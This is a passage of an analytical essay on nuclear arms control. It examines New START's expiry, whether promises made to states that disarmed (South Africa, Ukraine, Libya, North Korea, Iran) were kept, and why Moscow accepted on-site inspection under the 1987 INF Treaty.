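New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and required data exchanges and regular on-site inspections. Nobody has shown that Russia broke the numerical limits in a way that mattered. Inspections stopped first, then Russia suspended its participation, and finally the treaty expired.

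The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* recounts. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to restart them, saying that Western flight bans and visa rules kept its own inspectors out. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation altogether. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies openly wanted Russia's defeat. RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026) reports a further reason, that the two countries had signed their arms treaties in a climate of trust that no longer existed. Moscow said it would still observe the numerical limits.

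Ukrainian drones had hit Russian bomber bases in December 2022, and Putin accused the West of helping with such attacks. Governments often give bad reasons for keeping inspectors out, and Russia had started the war it was complaining about. Still, Coe and Vaynman's model would predict a refusal at such a moment, because what inspectors learned at a base might help somebody strike it. The case doesn't directly test the pressure view, since Western governments were arming Ukraine to stop an invasion, not to force Russia into an arms treaty. But it suggests that pressure can also lead a country to refuse inspections, and the assurance dilemma makes this more likely where the pressure looks like an attempt to defeat the target whatever it concedes.

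In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, so that the two could negotiate a successor. Trump did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without an agreed cap for the first time in more than fifty years.

Putin's offer is evidence against the claim that Russia will refuse any limit, but it required little of Russia. It would not have restored inspections, so the United States would have had to take Russia's warhead numbers partly on trust. Accepting would still have kept some restraint in place while the two sides talked and tested whether Moscow wanted a successor treaty.

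The talks since then have made no progress. At a meeting in Abu Dhabi as the treaty lapsed, American and Russian officials agreed to restore high-level contacts between their militaries, and the Kremlin said both sides saw the need for arms talks as soon as possible. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026) reports that in June the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, acknowledged signals from Washington but said American policy towards Russia would have to change before a full dialogue could resume. The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman said in September that talks should have restarted "yesterday". Three weeks later, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026), Ryabkov did not see the conditions for talks in place.

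The Shenzhen summit in November changed little. Ryabkov said the next day that the leaders' declaration might serve as a starting point, but that he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, whether with Washington alone or with China included. Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях* quotes him as insisting that nuclear risks cannot be separated from everything else that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies.

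Trachtenberg would presumably take this condition as a polite refusal. The condition also resembles the Soviet position in 1970, when Moscow most wanted limits on the technology in which it was behind. Golden Dome, the national missile-defence project Trump announced in 2025, could give Washington something to trade, as Safeguard did. But Nixon got his treaty by agreeing to give up nearly all of Safeguard, and Trump has promoted Golden Dome as a shield to build rather than trade.

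## How promises to disarming states were kept or broken

A state that gives up weapons is then exposed to whatever its rivals decide to do. Sceptics say a stronger rival's promise is worthless once the weapons are gone. Others, citing the same few countries, reply that governments have disarmed partly because they believed such promises, and that some of the promises were kept.

### South Africa

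South Africa gave up finished bombs and got almost nothing in writing in return. By the end of the 1980s it had built six nuclear devices and was working on a seventh. F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and soon ordered engineers to dismantle the devices. The engineers recast the highly enriched uranium, and officials later destroyed most of the design documents.

No country had promised South Africa security in exchange for giving up its nuclear weapons. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had already made general pledges not to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's non-nuclear members. President George H. W. Bush lifted the main American economic sanctions on the day South Africa joined, but he did so because it had met the conditions on apartheid that Congress had written into law.

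IAEA inspectors arrived after the bombs were gone, and de Klerk did not publicly admit they had existed until March 1993. The inspectors compared the enrichment plant's operating records with the uranium South Africa still held, since a gap might have meant a hidden bomb. They also visited the old weapons sites and supervised the closing of two test shafts in the Kalahari desert. They found no sign that anything was missing.

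Nobody attacked South Africa after it dismantled its nuclear weapons, and it kept the uranium from them, under inspection. But its safety hardly depended on promises. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet Union was collapsing, and the white government was negotiating its own departure from power. Many observers suspect that the government also wanted to keep the bombs out of its successors' hands.

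### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine, along with the missiles and bombers to carry them and a few thousand shorter-range nuclear weapons. This was the world's third-largest arsenal by number, but Ukraine could not fire it because Moscow held the launch codes. Ukraine had custody of the bases, claimed to own the warheads and could probably have blocked a launch. Specialists disagree about how quickly it could have taken full control. It had skilled engineers and a huge missile factory, but nowhere to make or service warheads.

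Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia. In return it got fuel for its nuclear power stations, American money for dismantling missiles and silos, and security promises from Russia, the United States and Britain. In the Budapest Memorandum, signed with Ukraine on 5 December 1994, the three countries promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about the promises.

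In the Budapest Memorandum, the United States, Britain and Russia did not promise to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text because "guarantees" might have suggested a commitment like NATO's. The Ukrainian and Russian texts nevertheless use a word that means guarantees. The US Senate never voted on the memorandum.

Ukraine's disarmament was easy to check. The last warheads had left for Russia by June 1996, and Ukraine had the right to monitor their dismantlement there. American inspectors checked the destruction of missiles and silos under an earlier treaty on strategic arms.

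Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Vladimir Putin argued in 2014 that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state, with which Russia had signed nothing. His foreign minister later wrongly claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons. The first promise in the Budapest Memorandum is to respect Ukraine's borders. The United States and Britain asked for the consultations that the memorandum provides for, but Russia would not take part. The two countries later imposed sanctions on Russia and armed Ukraine, though the memorandum required neither.

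Russia completely broke its promise not to use force, while the United States and Britain kept their promises, partly because they had promised so little. This does not mean that Ukraine should have kept the warheads. Ukraine was poor and newly independent, and it would have had to take control of them against the wishes of both Moscow and Washington. Russia might have attacked before Ukraine succeeded.

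### Libya

In December 2003 Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme, its chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The nuclear programme was still far from producing a bomb. According to Pauly, Libya had one working set of nine centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and had tested its centrifuges only when empty.

The promises Libya received were mostly spoken. Its negotiators asked for non-aggression pacts, but the Americans and British answered that Libya had to disarm first. Days before Libya announced that it would give up its weapons of mass destruction, British Prime Minister Tony Blair assured Muammar Gaddafi by telephone that both governments would respond positively. President George W. Bush then said publicly that leaders who gave up such weapons would find a path to better relations. In June 2006 Britain and Libya signed a joint letter promising not to use force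 against each other, but the United States never put such a promise in writing.

American and British experts checked Libya's account during two secret visits in late 2003, before the IAEA knew of the talks. Libya then opened its sites to the agency. By September 2004, Libya had shipped out everything it had bought from A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who ran a black market in nuclear technology.

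The United States rewarded Libya for disarming by lifting most of its sanctions and, in 2006, restoring full diplomatic relations. But when Gaddafi's army moved to crush an uprising in 2011, a Western-led coalition bombed his forces under a Security Council mandate to protect civilians. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October.

Pauly concludes from the memoirs of Barack Obama and his advisers that the 2003 bargain played no part in the decision to bomb. Obama recalled only that a few younger staff members feared that countries like Iran would decide they needed nuclear weapons. A promise can hardly restrain a government whose leaders do not think of it, though defenders of the intervention can say that nobody in 2003 had promised to stand by while Gaddafi massacred his own people.

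### Why Gaddafi agreed

For most of the 1980s and 1990s the United States wanted Gaddafi gone, and Pauly thinks this left nothing to negotiate. Libya hinted in 1992 that it might give up its nuclear programme and got a cool reception. One former insider later said Libyan officials had seen no benefit in disarming while Washington was trying to overthrow them. In 1995 Libya went back to Khan for more equipment.

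In 1998 the United States and Britain separated their demands on Libya. UN sanctions would end if Libya handed over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, but American sanctions would stay until it dealt with its weapons. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. As that dispute moved toward a settlement, Washington could drop regime change as an aim, and William Burns, the American diplomat who led the talks in 2001, told the Libyans so directly.

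After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Gaddafi feared the United States more, and he responded by paying A. Q. Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges. When Libya, the United States and Britain began talks about his weapons in March 2003, he suspected a trap. He told his foreign minister, "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD."

That October, American and British agents stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Some officials in Washington wanted to announce the seizure, but British and American intelligence officers instead flew to Tripoli and told Libya's intelligence chief in private. Libya let in the first group of experts within two weeks. Gaddafi's son Seif later said that his father had found the discretion reassuring, because a government looking for an excuse to attack would have publicised the seizure.

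Vice President Dick Cheney and others in the Bush administration argued more simply that the invasion of Iraq had frightened Gaddafi into disarming. Sanctions had also hurt Libya, which in 2003 was producing half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s and had a quarter of its workforce unemployed. The talks began shortly before the invasion, but American troops were already gathering, so the timing does not rule out Cheney's explanation. The seizure of the ship supports both accounts, since Gaddafi learned from it that his supplier was no longer safe to use.

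Pauly's best evidence comes from moments when Gaddafi became more afraid and less willing to disarm. One was the purchase from Khan after September 2001. Another came in December 2003, when American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi asked to postpone the announcement until Blair telephoned him. That delay lasted only days, so it is weak evidence. But the United States had threatened and sanctioned Libya for two decades without getting a nuclear deal, and it got one only after it stopped trying to remove Gaddafi. Pauly accepts that Gaddafi would not have disarmed without the pressure.

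### North Korea

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. It kept these facilities and any plutonium it had already extracted, and was to dismantle the facilities only as the United States met its own commitments.

Washington promised to organise the construction of two modern power reactors, less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003. It would supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the reactors were ready. It also promised to move towards normal relations and to give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The framework was a political agreement, not a treaty. Within weeks of the signing, the president's opponents won control of Congress, which had to approve much of the money.

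IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and confirmed that the freeze held. They had no right to search the rest of the country, where North Korea was working on a second route to the bomb, using enrichment technology from Khan.

The fuel oil often came late, and workers poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002. That October, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the NPT. It tested a bomb in 2006. Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, notes that some people blame the slow progress in building the reactors for the deal's collapse, but that North Korea cheated anyway.

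Both complaints are fair, and it is hard to say which failure caused the other. But the phased design limited the damage. North Korea made no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years, and the United States had not delivered any reactors when the deal collapsed.

Later promises achieved less. In 2005 the United States declared that it had no intention of attacking North Korea, and in 2018 President Trump offered its leader, Kim Jong Un, unspecified security guarantees. Their 2019 summit in Hanoi ended without a deal after Kim offered to close only part of his programme in return for relief from the main sanctions.

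By late 2026 Kim needed American promises much less. *Kim Jong Un ignores Trump outreach*, a Tehran Times article relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, puts his arsenal at roughly 60 warheads, about double the number in 2019. It reports that American officials floated a formal end to the Korean War, liaison offices and a statement that did not demand disarmament, all in exchange for limits on testing. Kim refused. He has a defence treaty with Russia, which reportedly supplies military technology in return for North Korean troops and shells.

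Nobody outside North Korea knows the size of its nuclear arsenal. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump floats Kim Jong-un meeting, but Korean envoy sees no concrete progress* cites a former South Korean defence minister's estimate of 80 to 120 weapons. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, now wants to start with a freeze, arguing that aiming for disarmament under present conditions would achieve nothing. The Agreed Framework also began with a freeze, when North Korea had at most one or two bombs.

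### Iran and the 2015 deal

In 2015 Iran was getting close to being able to make a nuclear bomb, but it had none to give up. It agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges, stop enriching uranium beyond 3.67%, ship out nearly all its enriched uranium and change the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium. American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough material for a bomb. They thought a year was long enough to detect an attempt and destroy the facilities.

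In return, the United States, five other powers and the European Union promised to lift their nuclear sanctions. Iranian negotiators worried that Washington would bring the same sanctions back under another name, such as terrorism, so under the agreement, that would be a violation. The deal was not a treaty, and President Obama suspended American sanctions on his own authority. Forty-seven Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in a letter that his successor could undo the agreement with "the stroke of a pen".

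Inspectors got much wider access than ordinary safeguards give them, including to uranium mills and the centrifuge supply chain. Iran complied, as the Trump administration certified in 2017. Iran's economy grew by 13.4% in 2016, although many foreign banks stayed away for fear of American fines.

Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. In 2015, American officials had expected Iran to be protected if the other powers stayed in, because a government that withdrew by itself would be isolated. The other powers did stay in, but this didn't protect Iran, because the United States threatened to punish foreign companies that traded with it, and most of them left Iran.

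Those who credit sanctions with the 2015 deal have good evidence. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and cut Iranian banks off from the main network for international payments. Iran's crude exports halved between 2011 and 2013, and secret talks with the United States began in the summer of 2012. Hassan Rouhani won the presidency a year later after telling voters that it was good to have centrifuges spinning, as long as people's lives were spinning too.

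Pauly agrees that Iran would not have signed the nuclear deal without the sanctions, but doubts that they were enough. Iran made its concessions when its oil exports had fallen to just over a million barrels a day. After Trump withdrew from the deal, exports fell to that level again in mid-2018 and to below half a million by 2020. This time Iran enriched more uranium, eventually to 60%, close to the 90% used in weapons. Pauly thinks Iran acted differently because its leaders no longer believed concessions would end the punishment.

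The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Washington was now making twelve demands, which covered missiles and Iran's allies in the region as well as the nuclear programme, and a government may refuse a larger demand even if it trusts the promise attached. Iran could also hope for a different American president in 2021. The original deal had let Iran keep enriching uranium. Pauly plays down that concession in his book because Iran had expected it for years, but in his later paper on Korea he says it helped to speed up the talks.

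In 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, fear led Iran to shelve a plan to build five warheads, even though Washington offered it no reassurance. But Iran continued some of the research under civilian cover, and outsiders could not check how much had stopped.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

President Biden began talks in 2021 to revive the nuclear deal with Iran, but they failed. Iran had asked for a written commitment that no future American government would abandon the deal, which one American official called "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make".

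In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and the United States joined in by bombing the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran was negotiating with Washington at the time, as the analyst Ghoncheh Tazmini points out in TRT Global's *Gantung kerjasama dengan IAEA, apa langkah seterusnya untuk Iran dan program nuklearnya?* In July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law. Its government later let inspectors return to sites that had not been bombed.

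The same thing happened eight months later. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) describes talks in Geneva in February 2026, at which IAEA head Rafael Grossi advised on verifying a new agreement. The third round ended on 26 February without a deal. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but by November there was no settlement or nuclear agreement.

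The attacks damaged Iran's nuclear sites, but they also left outsiders knowing less about its programme. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Those who favour force can point to this as a real result. But inspectors have lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which could supply up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspections took place almost daily before June 2025.

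Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that losing track of the uranium does not mean that Iran has moved it towards a weapon, and that the figure describes the stock on 13 June 2025, not the current amount.

Iran keeps inspectors away because it fears both attack and exposure. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that they could not return until the war was over for good, and he suspected that the request to visit the bombed sites was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. An attacker would indeed learn from an inspector's report on a bombed tunnel whether to bomb it again. The State Department made matters worse by offering up to $20 million for information about the programme, which Iranian officials said might tempt inspectors to spy. The Insider's *AP* reports that Iran still says it will return to full compliance when conditions allow.

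### What later leaders learned

North Korean officials have cited Libya since the bombing began. In March 2011 the foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament a trick that had left the country open to invasion. When Trump's adviser John Bolton proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, a senior North Korean diplomat replied angrily that his country was not Libya. AFP's *North Korea's Kim open to US talks, has 'fond memories' of Trump* (2025) reports that Kim said in September 2025 that everyone knew how Washington behaves "after it forces a country to give up its nuclear arms", though he did not name the country.

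North Korea had tested two nuclear bombs before 2011, so what happened to Libya that year cannot be why it built them. Libya may be a reason North Korea keeps the bomb, or just a convenient justification. Lim Eul-chul, a South Korean specialist interviewed for The Standard's *Why Kim didn't meet Trump, despite the hype* (2026), thinks Kim probably learned more from his own experience in Hanoi, and concluded there that no American administration could be trusted.

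Iran's supreme leader, Khamenei, publicly drew the same lesson from Libya in March 2011. He said Gaddafi had packed up his nuclear equipment and handed it to the West, and told Iranians to look at what had become of him. Khamenei also called the United States "known for backpedaling on its commitments". Yet his government opened secret talks with Washington in 2012 and signed a deal in 2015. Pauly takes this as evidence that patient diplomacy can overcome a bad reputation.

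The American withdrawal of 2018 damaged later talks more than Libya's fate had, perhaps because this time Iran was the injured party. Iran demanded more afterward but was still interested in a deal. Its negotiators came back in 2021 and 2025, and again in February 2026, after the United States had already bombed Iran once. The second attack may have ended that interest. ABC Color's *Crecen en Irán los llamados a desarrollar el arma nuclear* (2026) describes growing calls for a bomb, which the foreign ministry's spokesman justified by listing the American withdrawal, the sanctions and the air strikes.

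On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose Iran's supreme leader, asked officials to consider leaving the NPT. The Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity* reports that the Assembly also warned that concessions would not end American hostility. This is close to what Pauly's theory predicts of a state that expects punishment whatever it does. But Iran remains in the treaty, and the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council said in November that there had been no new decision on nuclear weapons, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

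Statements like these are weak evidence on their own, because a government that wants a bomb will cite Libya whether or not it was ever open to a deal. Governments' later actions are more informative, and Iran's repeated return to negotiations counts against the claim that one broken promise ends diplomacy. A state's record still matters somewhat, as the survey experiment on China and Vietnam found.

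### Which promises held

The table separates the reward each state expected soon after it complied from the restraint it hoped for later.

| State | Reward for complying | Later restraint |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Sanctions ended, though for other reasons | Held |
| Ukraine | Reactor fuel and money arrived | Russia used force after 19 years |
| Libya | Washington ended most sanctions | Western states used force after 7 years |
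| North Korea | Oil came late and the reactors never came | The United States has not attacked |
| Iran | Sanctions eased in January 2016 | Washington restored them after 28 months and bombed in 2025 |

States that complied usually received the promised rewards. They were in more danger years later, when a new government took office or a new quarrel began. This fits the distinction between fear of immediate punishment and fear of what a later government will do, and suggests that the second fear deserves more weight than Pauly gives it. His theory explains why leaders sign, but a leader who signs for good reasons can still be overthrown and killed years later, as Gaddafi was.

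The legal form of the promise made little visible difference. Ukraine had a signed memorandum and Libya had a signed letter from Britain, while South Africa had no special promise and was the safest of the five. It mattered more whether the stronger state later found a reason to break its word and expected to get away with it. Russia wanted control over Ukraine, and Trump expected a better deal from a weaker Iran. No state had a similar reason to turn on South Africa.

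Keeping some ability to rebuild its nuclear program gave Iran only limited protection. When the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal, Iran responded by using its remaining centrifuges to enrich more uranium. The growing stockpile did not bring back sanctions relief, and it gave Israel and the United States a reason to attack. North Korea kept its plutonium and finished its bombs, but its survival does not prove that the bombs protected it, because it could shell Seoul with conventional artillery long before it had nuclear weapons. These two cases suggest that a state is most vulnerable when it is close enough to a weapon to alarm its enemies but has too little force to deter them.

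In all five countries, inspectors checked only the state giving up weapons, and their work did not protect that state if the other side later changed its mind.

The five cases also overstate how often promises fail, because broken promises get more attention than kept ones. People discuss Ukraine because Russia invaded it. Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up Soviet warheads and received matching memoranda in Budapest on the same day, and Russia has not invaded either of them. This does not show that the memoranda protected them, since both stayed on better terms with Moscow than Ukraine did.

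A fair assessment would compare every state that gave up a weapon or programme after an adversary's promise with similar states that refused. The list would be short, and even a complete one could not show whether Gaddafi would have survived 2011 if he had kept his centrifuges, or whether another state would have bombed them first.

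## Why the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in 1987

Unlike the disarmament deals with Libya and Iran, the INF Treaty of 1987 sent inspectors in both directions. It allowed Americans to live beside a Soviet missile factory for up to thirteen years. The Soviet Union had resisted inspection for the previous thirty years. In 1955 Soviet officials rejected President Eisenhower's plan for mutual overflights as a cover for spying, and in later talks on a nuclear test ban they said compulsory inspections would amount to espionage.

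Pressure, safer inspections, reassurance and new leadership could each explain why the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in 1987. Distinguishing between these explanations requires looking at when the Soviet position changed and what Moscow offered.

### From walkout to treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in response, 108 of them Pershing II ballistic missiles and the rest cruise missiles, while offering to negotiate. Talks opened in November 1981. Reagan proposed to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles, but Soviet leaders would not trade existing missiles for ones NATO had yet to deploy. The chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately outlined a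 compromise in July 1982, but both governments rejected it. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

The two governments agreed in January 1985 to hold new talks, which opened in March, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan came close to agreeing to remove these missiles from Europe. But Gorbachev insisted on a single package that would also restrict the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile-defence programme. Reagan called this "a major step backward" in *National Security Decision Directive 260*.

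Gorbachev dropped the condition in February 1987. In April he told George Shultz, the American secretary of state, that he would include shorter-range missiles and accept very thorough inspection. By July the Soviet Union had formally agreed to eliminate both kinds of missile worldwide, and Gorbachev and Reagan signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December.

The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 to comply with the ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993).

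Each side could carry out several kinds of inspection:

- Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect, baseline inspections compared the missiles at declared sites with the numbers each side had handed over.
- Inspectors watched the destruction of missiles and launchers, and visited closed sites to confirm that banned activity had stopped.
- Short-notice visits went to declared and former bases and support sites. Each side could make 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all.
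- Up to 30 inspectors could watch the gates of one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and Magna, Utah.

Inspectors had no right to search undeclared sites. If the Soviet Union hid missiles in a forest, the United States would have to find them through its own intelligence gathering.

### Political upheaval as an opening

Jane Vaynman, who developed the transparency–security trade-off with Andrew Coe, has since argued in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that political volatility inside a state can also make arms control possible. A new leader or a wave of protest might change a country's foreign policy, so its rivals become less sure of what they know about it.

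The effect of doubt depends on what the states expected of each other before. States that expected each other to behave may have relied on an informal understanding. Once they have doubts, they hedge by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. States that expected each other to cheat had no agreement. Doubt gives them a reason to risk one, but only with heavy monitoring.

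In an invented example, mutual restraint is worth 6 to a state and no deal is worth 0. If the rival cheats, the state loses 10 with no monitoring, 6 with light monitoring and 1 with inspections that give early warning. Light monitoring lowers the state's payoff by 0.5, and inspections lower it by 2 through their expense and the secrets they expose.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Inspections | Best choice |
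|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.3 | Informal restraint |
| 25% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.25 | Light monitoring |
| 50% | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Inspections |
| 90% | −8.4 | −5.3 | −2.3 | No deal |

When a state's estimate of the chance that its rival will cheat falls from 90% to 50%, it still does not trust its rival, but a deal with inspections becomes worth trying. If the inspections were less effective, a 50% chance of cheating would be too high.

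Vaynman tests the theory on about 225 agreements signed since 1713, which makes arms control only slightly more common than war between states. She counts any written commitment to restrain weapons or military activity, so the set includes both the NPT and the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors forced on Germany. She compares pairs of states that signed agreements with pairs that did not. Her measures of volatility include changes of leader, changes of cabinet, demonstrations, riots and strikes. She estimates how volatility relates to the chance of an agreement and to the amount of monitoring in it.

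Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, which has the same title as the book, used an earlier version of the data covering 1816 to 2007. After she controlled for other causes, leadership change and public unrest both made agreements more likely. Their effect on monitoring depended on the two states' past relations, as the theory predicts. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and the size matters because agreements are so rare. If a pair of rivals had a 1% chance of an agreement in a normal year, and leadership change or unrest doubled it, 98 out of 100 such years would still pass without one.

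The data have other weaknesses. Leaders and cabinets change often, so a researcher needs to specify in advance which changes count. A multilateral treaty with fifty members creates 1,225 pairs of states that all signed the same text, and the researcher has to avoid treating these pairs as independent decisions. Riots and cabinet changes are also only indirect evidence of what foreign governments believed. The case studies are therefore important, and the INF Treaty is the main one.

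### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what one would expect to find in the INF negotiations if each explanation were right.

| Explanation | When Moscow should accept inspection | What it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | After the American missiles arrive | As little as Washington will settle for |
| Milder trade-off | After somebody finds a way to inspect without exposing secrets | Narrow access only |
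| Reassurance | After Washington promises or shows restraint | Terms that keep it safe once it disarms |
| New leadership | After 1985, and in several negotiations at once | Access that the old guard opposed |
| Uncertainty (Vaynman) | While each side doubts its old view of the other | Heavy monitoring, because trust is still low |

American military pressure is a good explanation for why the Soviet Union agreed to give up the missiles. The treaty gave Reagan what he had asked for in 1981, and without American missiles in Europe he would have had little to trade. The National Security Archive says the Soviet military backed the treaty because the American missiles could reach Soviet targets so quickly, although many officers opposed including shorter-range weapons. The Soviet Union had also agreed to resume talks before Gorbachev took office.

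The pressure explanation accounts less well for the timing, since Moscow first responded to the deployments by walking out of the talks. Its defenders can reply that Soviet leaders were waiting to see whether protests in Western Europe would get the missiles removed. But in February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on these missiles without requiring any limits on SDI, which was an odd time to give up that leverage if fear of SDI was driving him.

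The best document on that decision is a memorandum to Gorbachev from his adviser Alexander Yakovlev, dated 25 February 1987. Yakovlev wrote that hardliners dominated the American administration and that the Iran–Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan. He thought Moscow would need a major initiative to get any agreement before Reagan left office. Moscow was also about to resume nuclear testing, and he argued that a bold offer would limit the damage to its image in Europe. His case relied little on Soviet security or SDI. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, agreed the next day to separate the missile talks from the rest.

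Gorbachev's concessions also did not follow the American reassurance that Pauly's theory of coercive assurance would lead one to expect. At Geneva in November 1985, the two leaders had declared that a nuclear war could not be won and that neither would seek military superiority. By early 1987, however, Gorbachev was complaining to the Politburo that Washington had backed away from what it had discussed at Reykjavik, and he made his offers despite this.

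One later reassurance did matter, and it concerned West Germany's own shorter-range Pershing missiles, which had American warheads. In June 1987 the Pentagon made matters worse by proposing to convert some of the American Pershing IIs and give them to the Germans. In August Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to eliminate the German missiles once the superpowers had destroyed theirs. Washington refused to negotiate over an ally's weapons but assured Moscow that it would not reuse the warheads in another form. Gorbachev had already decided he wanted the deal, and this closed a loophole in it.

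Gorbachev may also have been trying to reassure the West. He gave up more than twice as many missiles as Reagan, including 239 new SS-23s whose range, by the Soviet account, was 400 kilometres, too short for the treaty to cover. A government planning to attack Europe would hardly have agreed to this, but a leader who simply thought the missiles were useless might have, so we cannot tell from the unequal numbers whether he meant to send a signal.

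### Who decided what was too secret to show

Coe and Vaynman argue that the talks failed in 1983 but succeeded in 1987 because both governments by then saw less of a trade-off between transparency and security. Satellites could count fixed silos but could easily lose track of mobile launchers, so the treaty needed inspectors.

The missile factory at Votkinsk was the hardest place to inspect without exposing secrets. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports that it made both the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, a larger intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted. An SS-20 could therefore have left the factory inside an SS-25's container. American engineers developed an X-ray device that could measure a missile's second stage through the container, so inspectors could tell the two apart without learning much about the SS-25's design. The Soviet Union watched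 the device closely and later complained that its images covered several centimetres more than the rules allowed.

The limited inspections in the final treaty fit this account well, but the timing fits less well. The failure of the first round is weak evidence for the account, because the two sides still disagreed widely about which missiles to limit. Coe and Vaynman date the most sweeping American demand, "anytime, anywhere" inspection, to that first round, but the National Security Archive says the United States proposed it in March 1987 and was surprised when Moscow accepted. If the Archive is right, Moscow accepted wide access before Washington narrowed its demand.

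In one respect, Soviet negotiators asked for more inspection than the Americans did. Yuli Vorontsov, who led the Soviet delegation, noted that the Americans wanted inspectors to stop at the factory gates, while his side proposed to let them inside. If the Soviet Union had accepted inspection only because it now revealed less, it would not be expected to make that offer unless it was bluffing.

Moscow also changed its policy in other talks, where the X-ray device was irrelevant. In July 1986 it let private American scientists set up seismic instruments near its main nuclear test site. At Stockholm that September it agreed to let foreign inspectors check military exercises on its territory, with no right of refusal. In August 1987 it accepted compulsory challenge inspections in the chemical weapons talks. This pattern suggests a general change of policy in Moscow, as we would expect if the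 leadership explanation is correct.

Records of a Politburo meeting in August 1986 show that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, opposed inspections of conventional forces in Europe because foreigners would see how weak and disorganised some Soviet divisions were. He said they would "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him and then sent him to discuss inspections with the Americans. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that opponents of inspection had mostly been trying to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies".

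British ministers had refused inspections in the 1930s for a similar reason, but they were protecting a secret of their own. Gorbachev had less to lose from exposing his generals' failures, and inspections would help him supervise the military and its factories. The new Soviet leaders did not think hiding the condition of their divisions was worth giving up a treaty.

Coe and Vaynman count this history as support for their account, which turns on how severe leaders think the trade-off is. That is fair, but it means the trade-off explanation depends on the change of leadership. The fear of exposure may also have eased because Gorbachev thought an American attack unlikely, in which case reassurance played a part. These causes cannot be fully separated using the documents.

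### New aims, or new doubts about them

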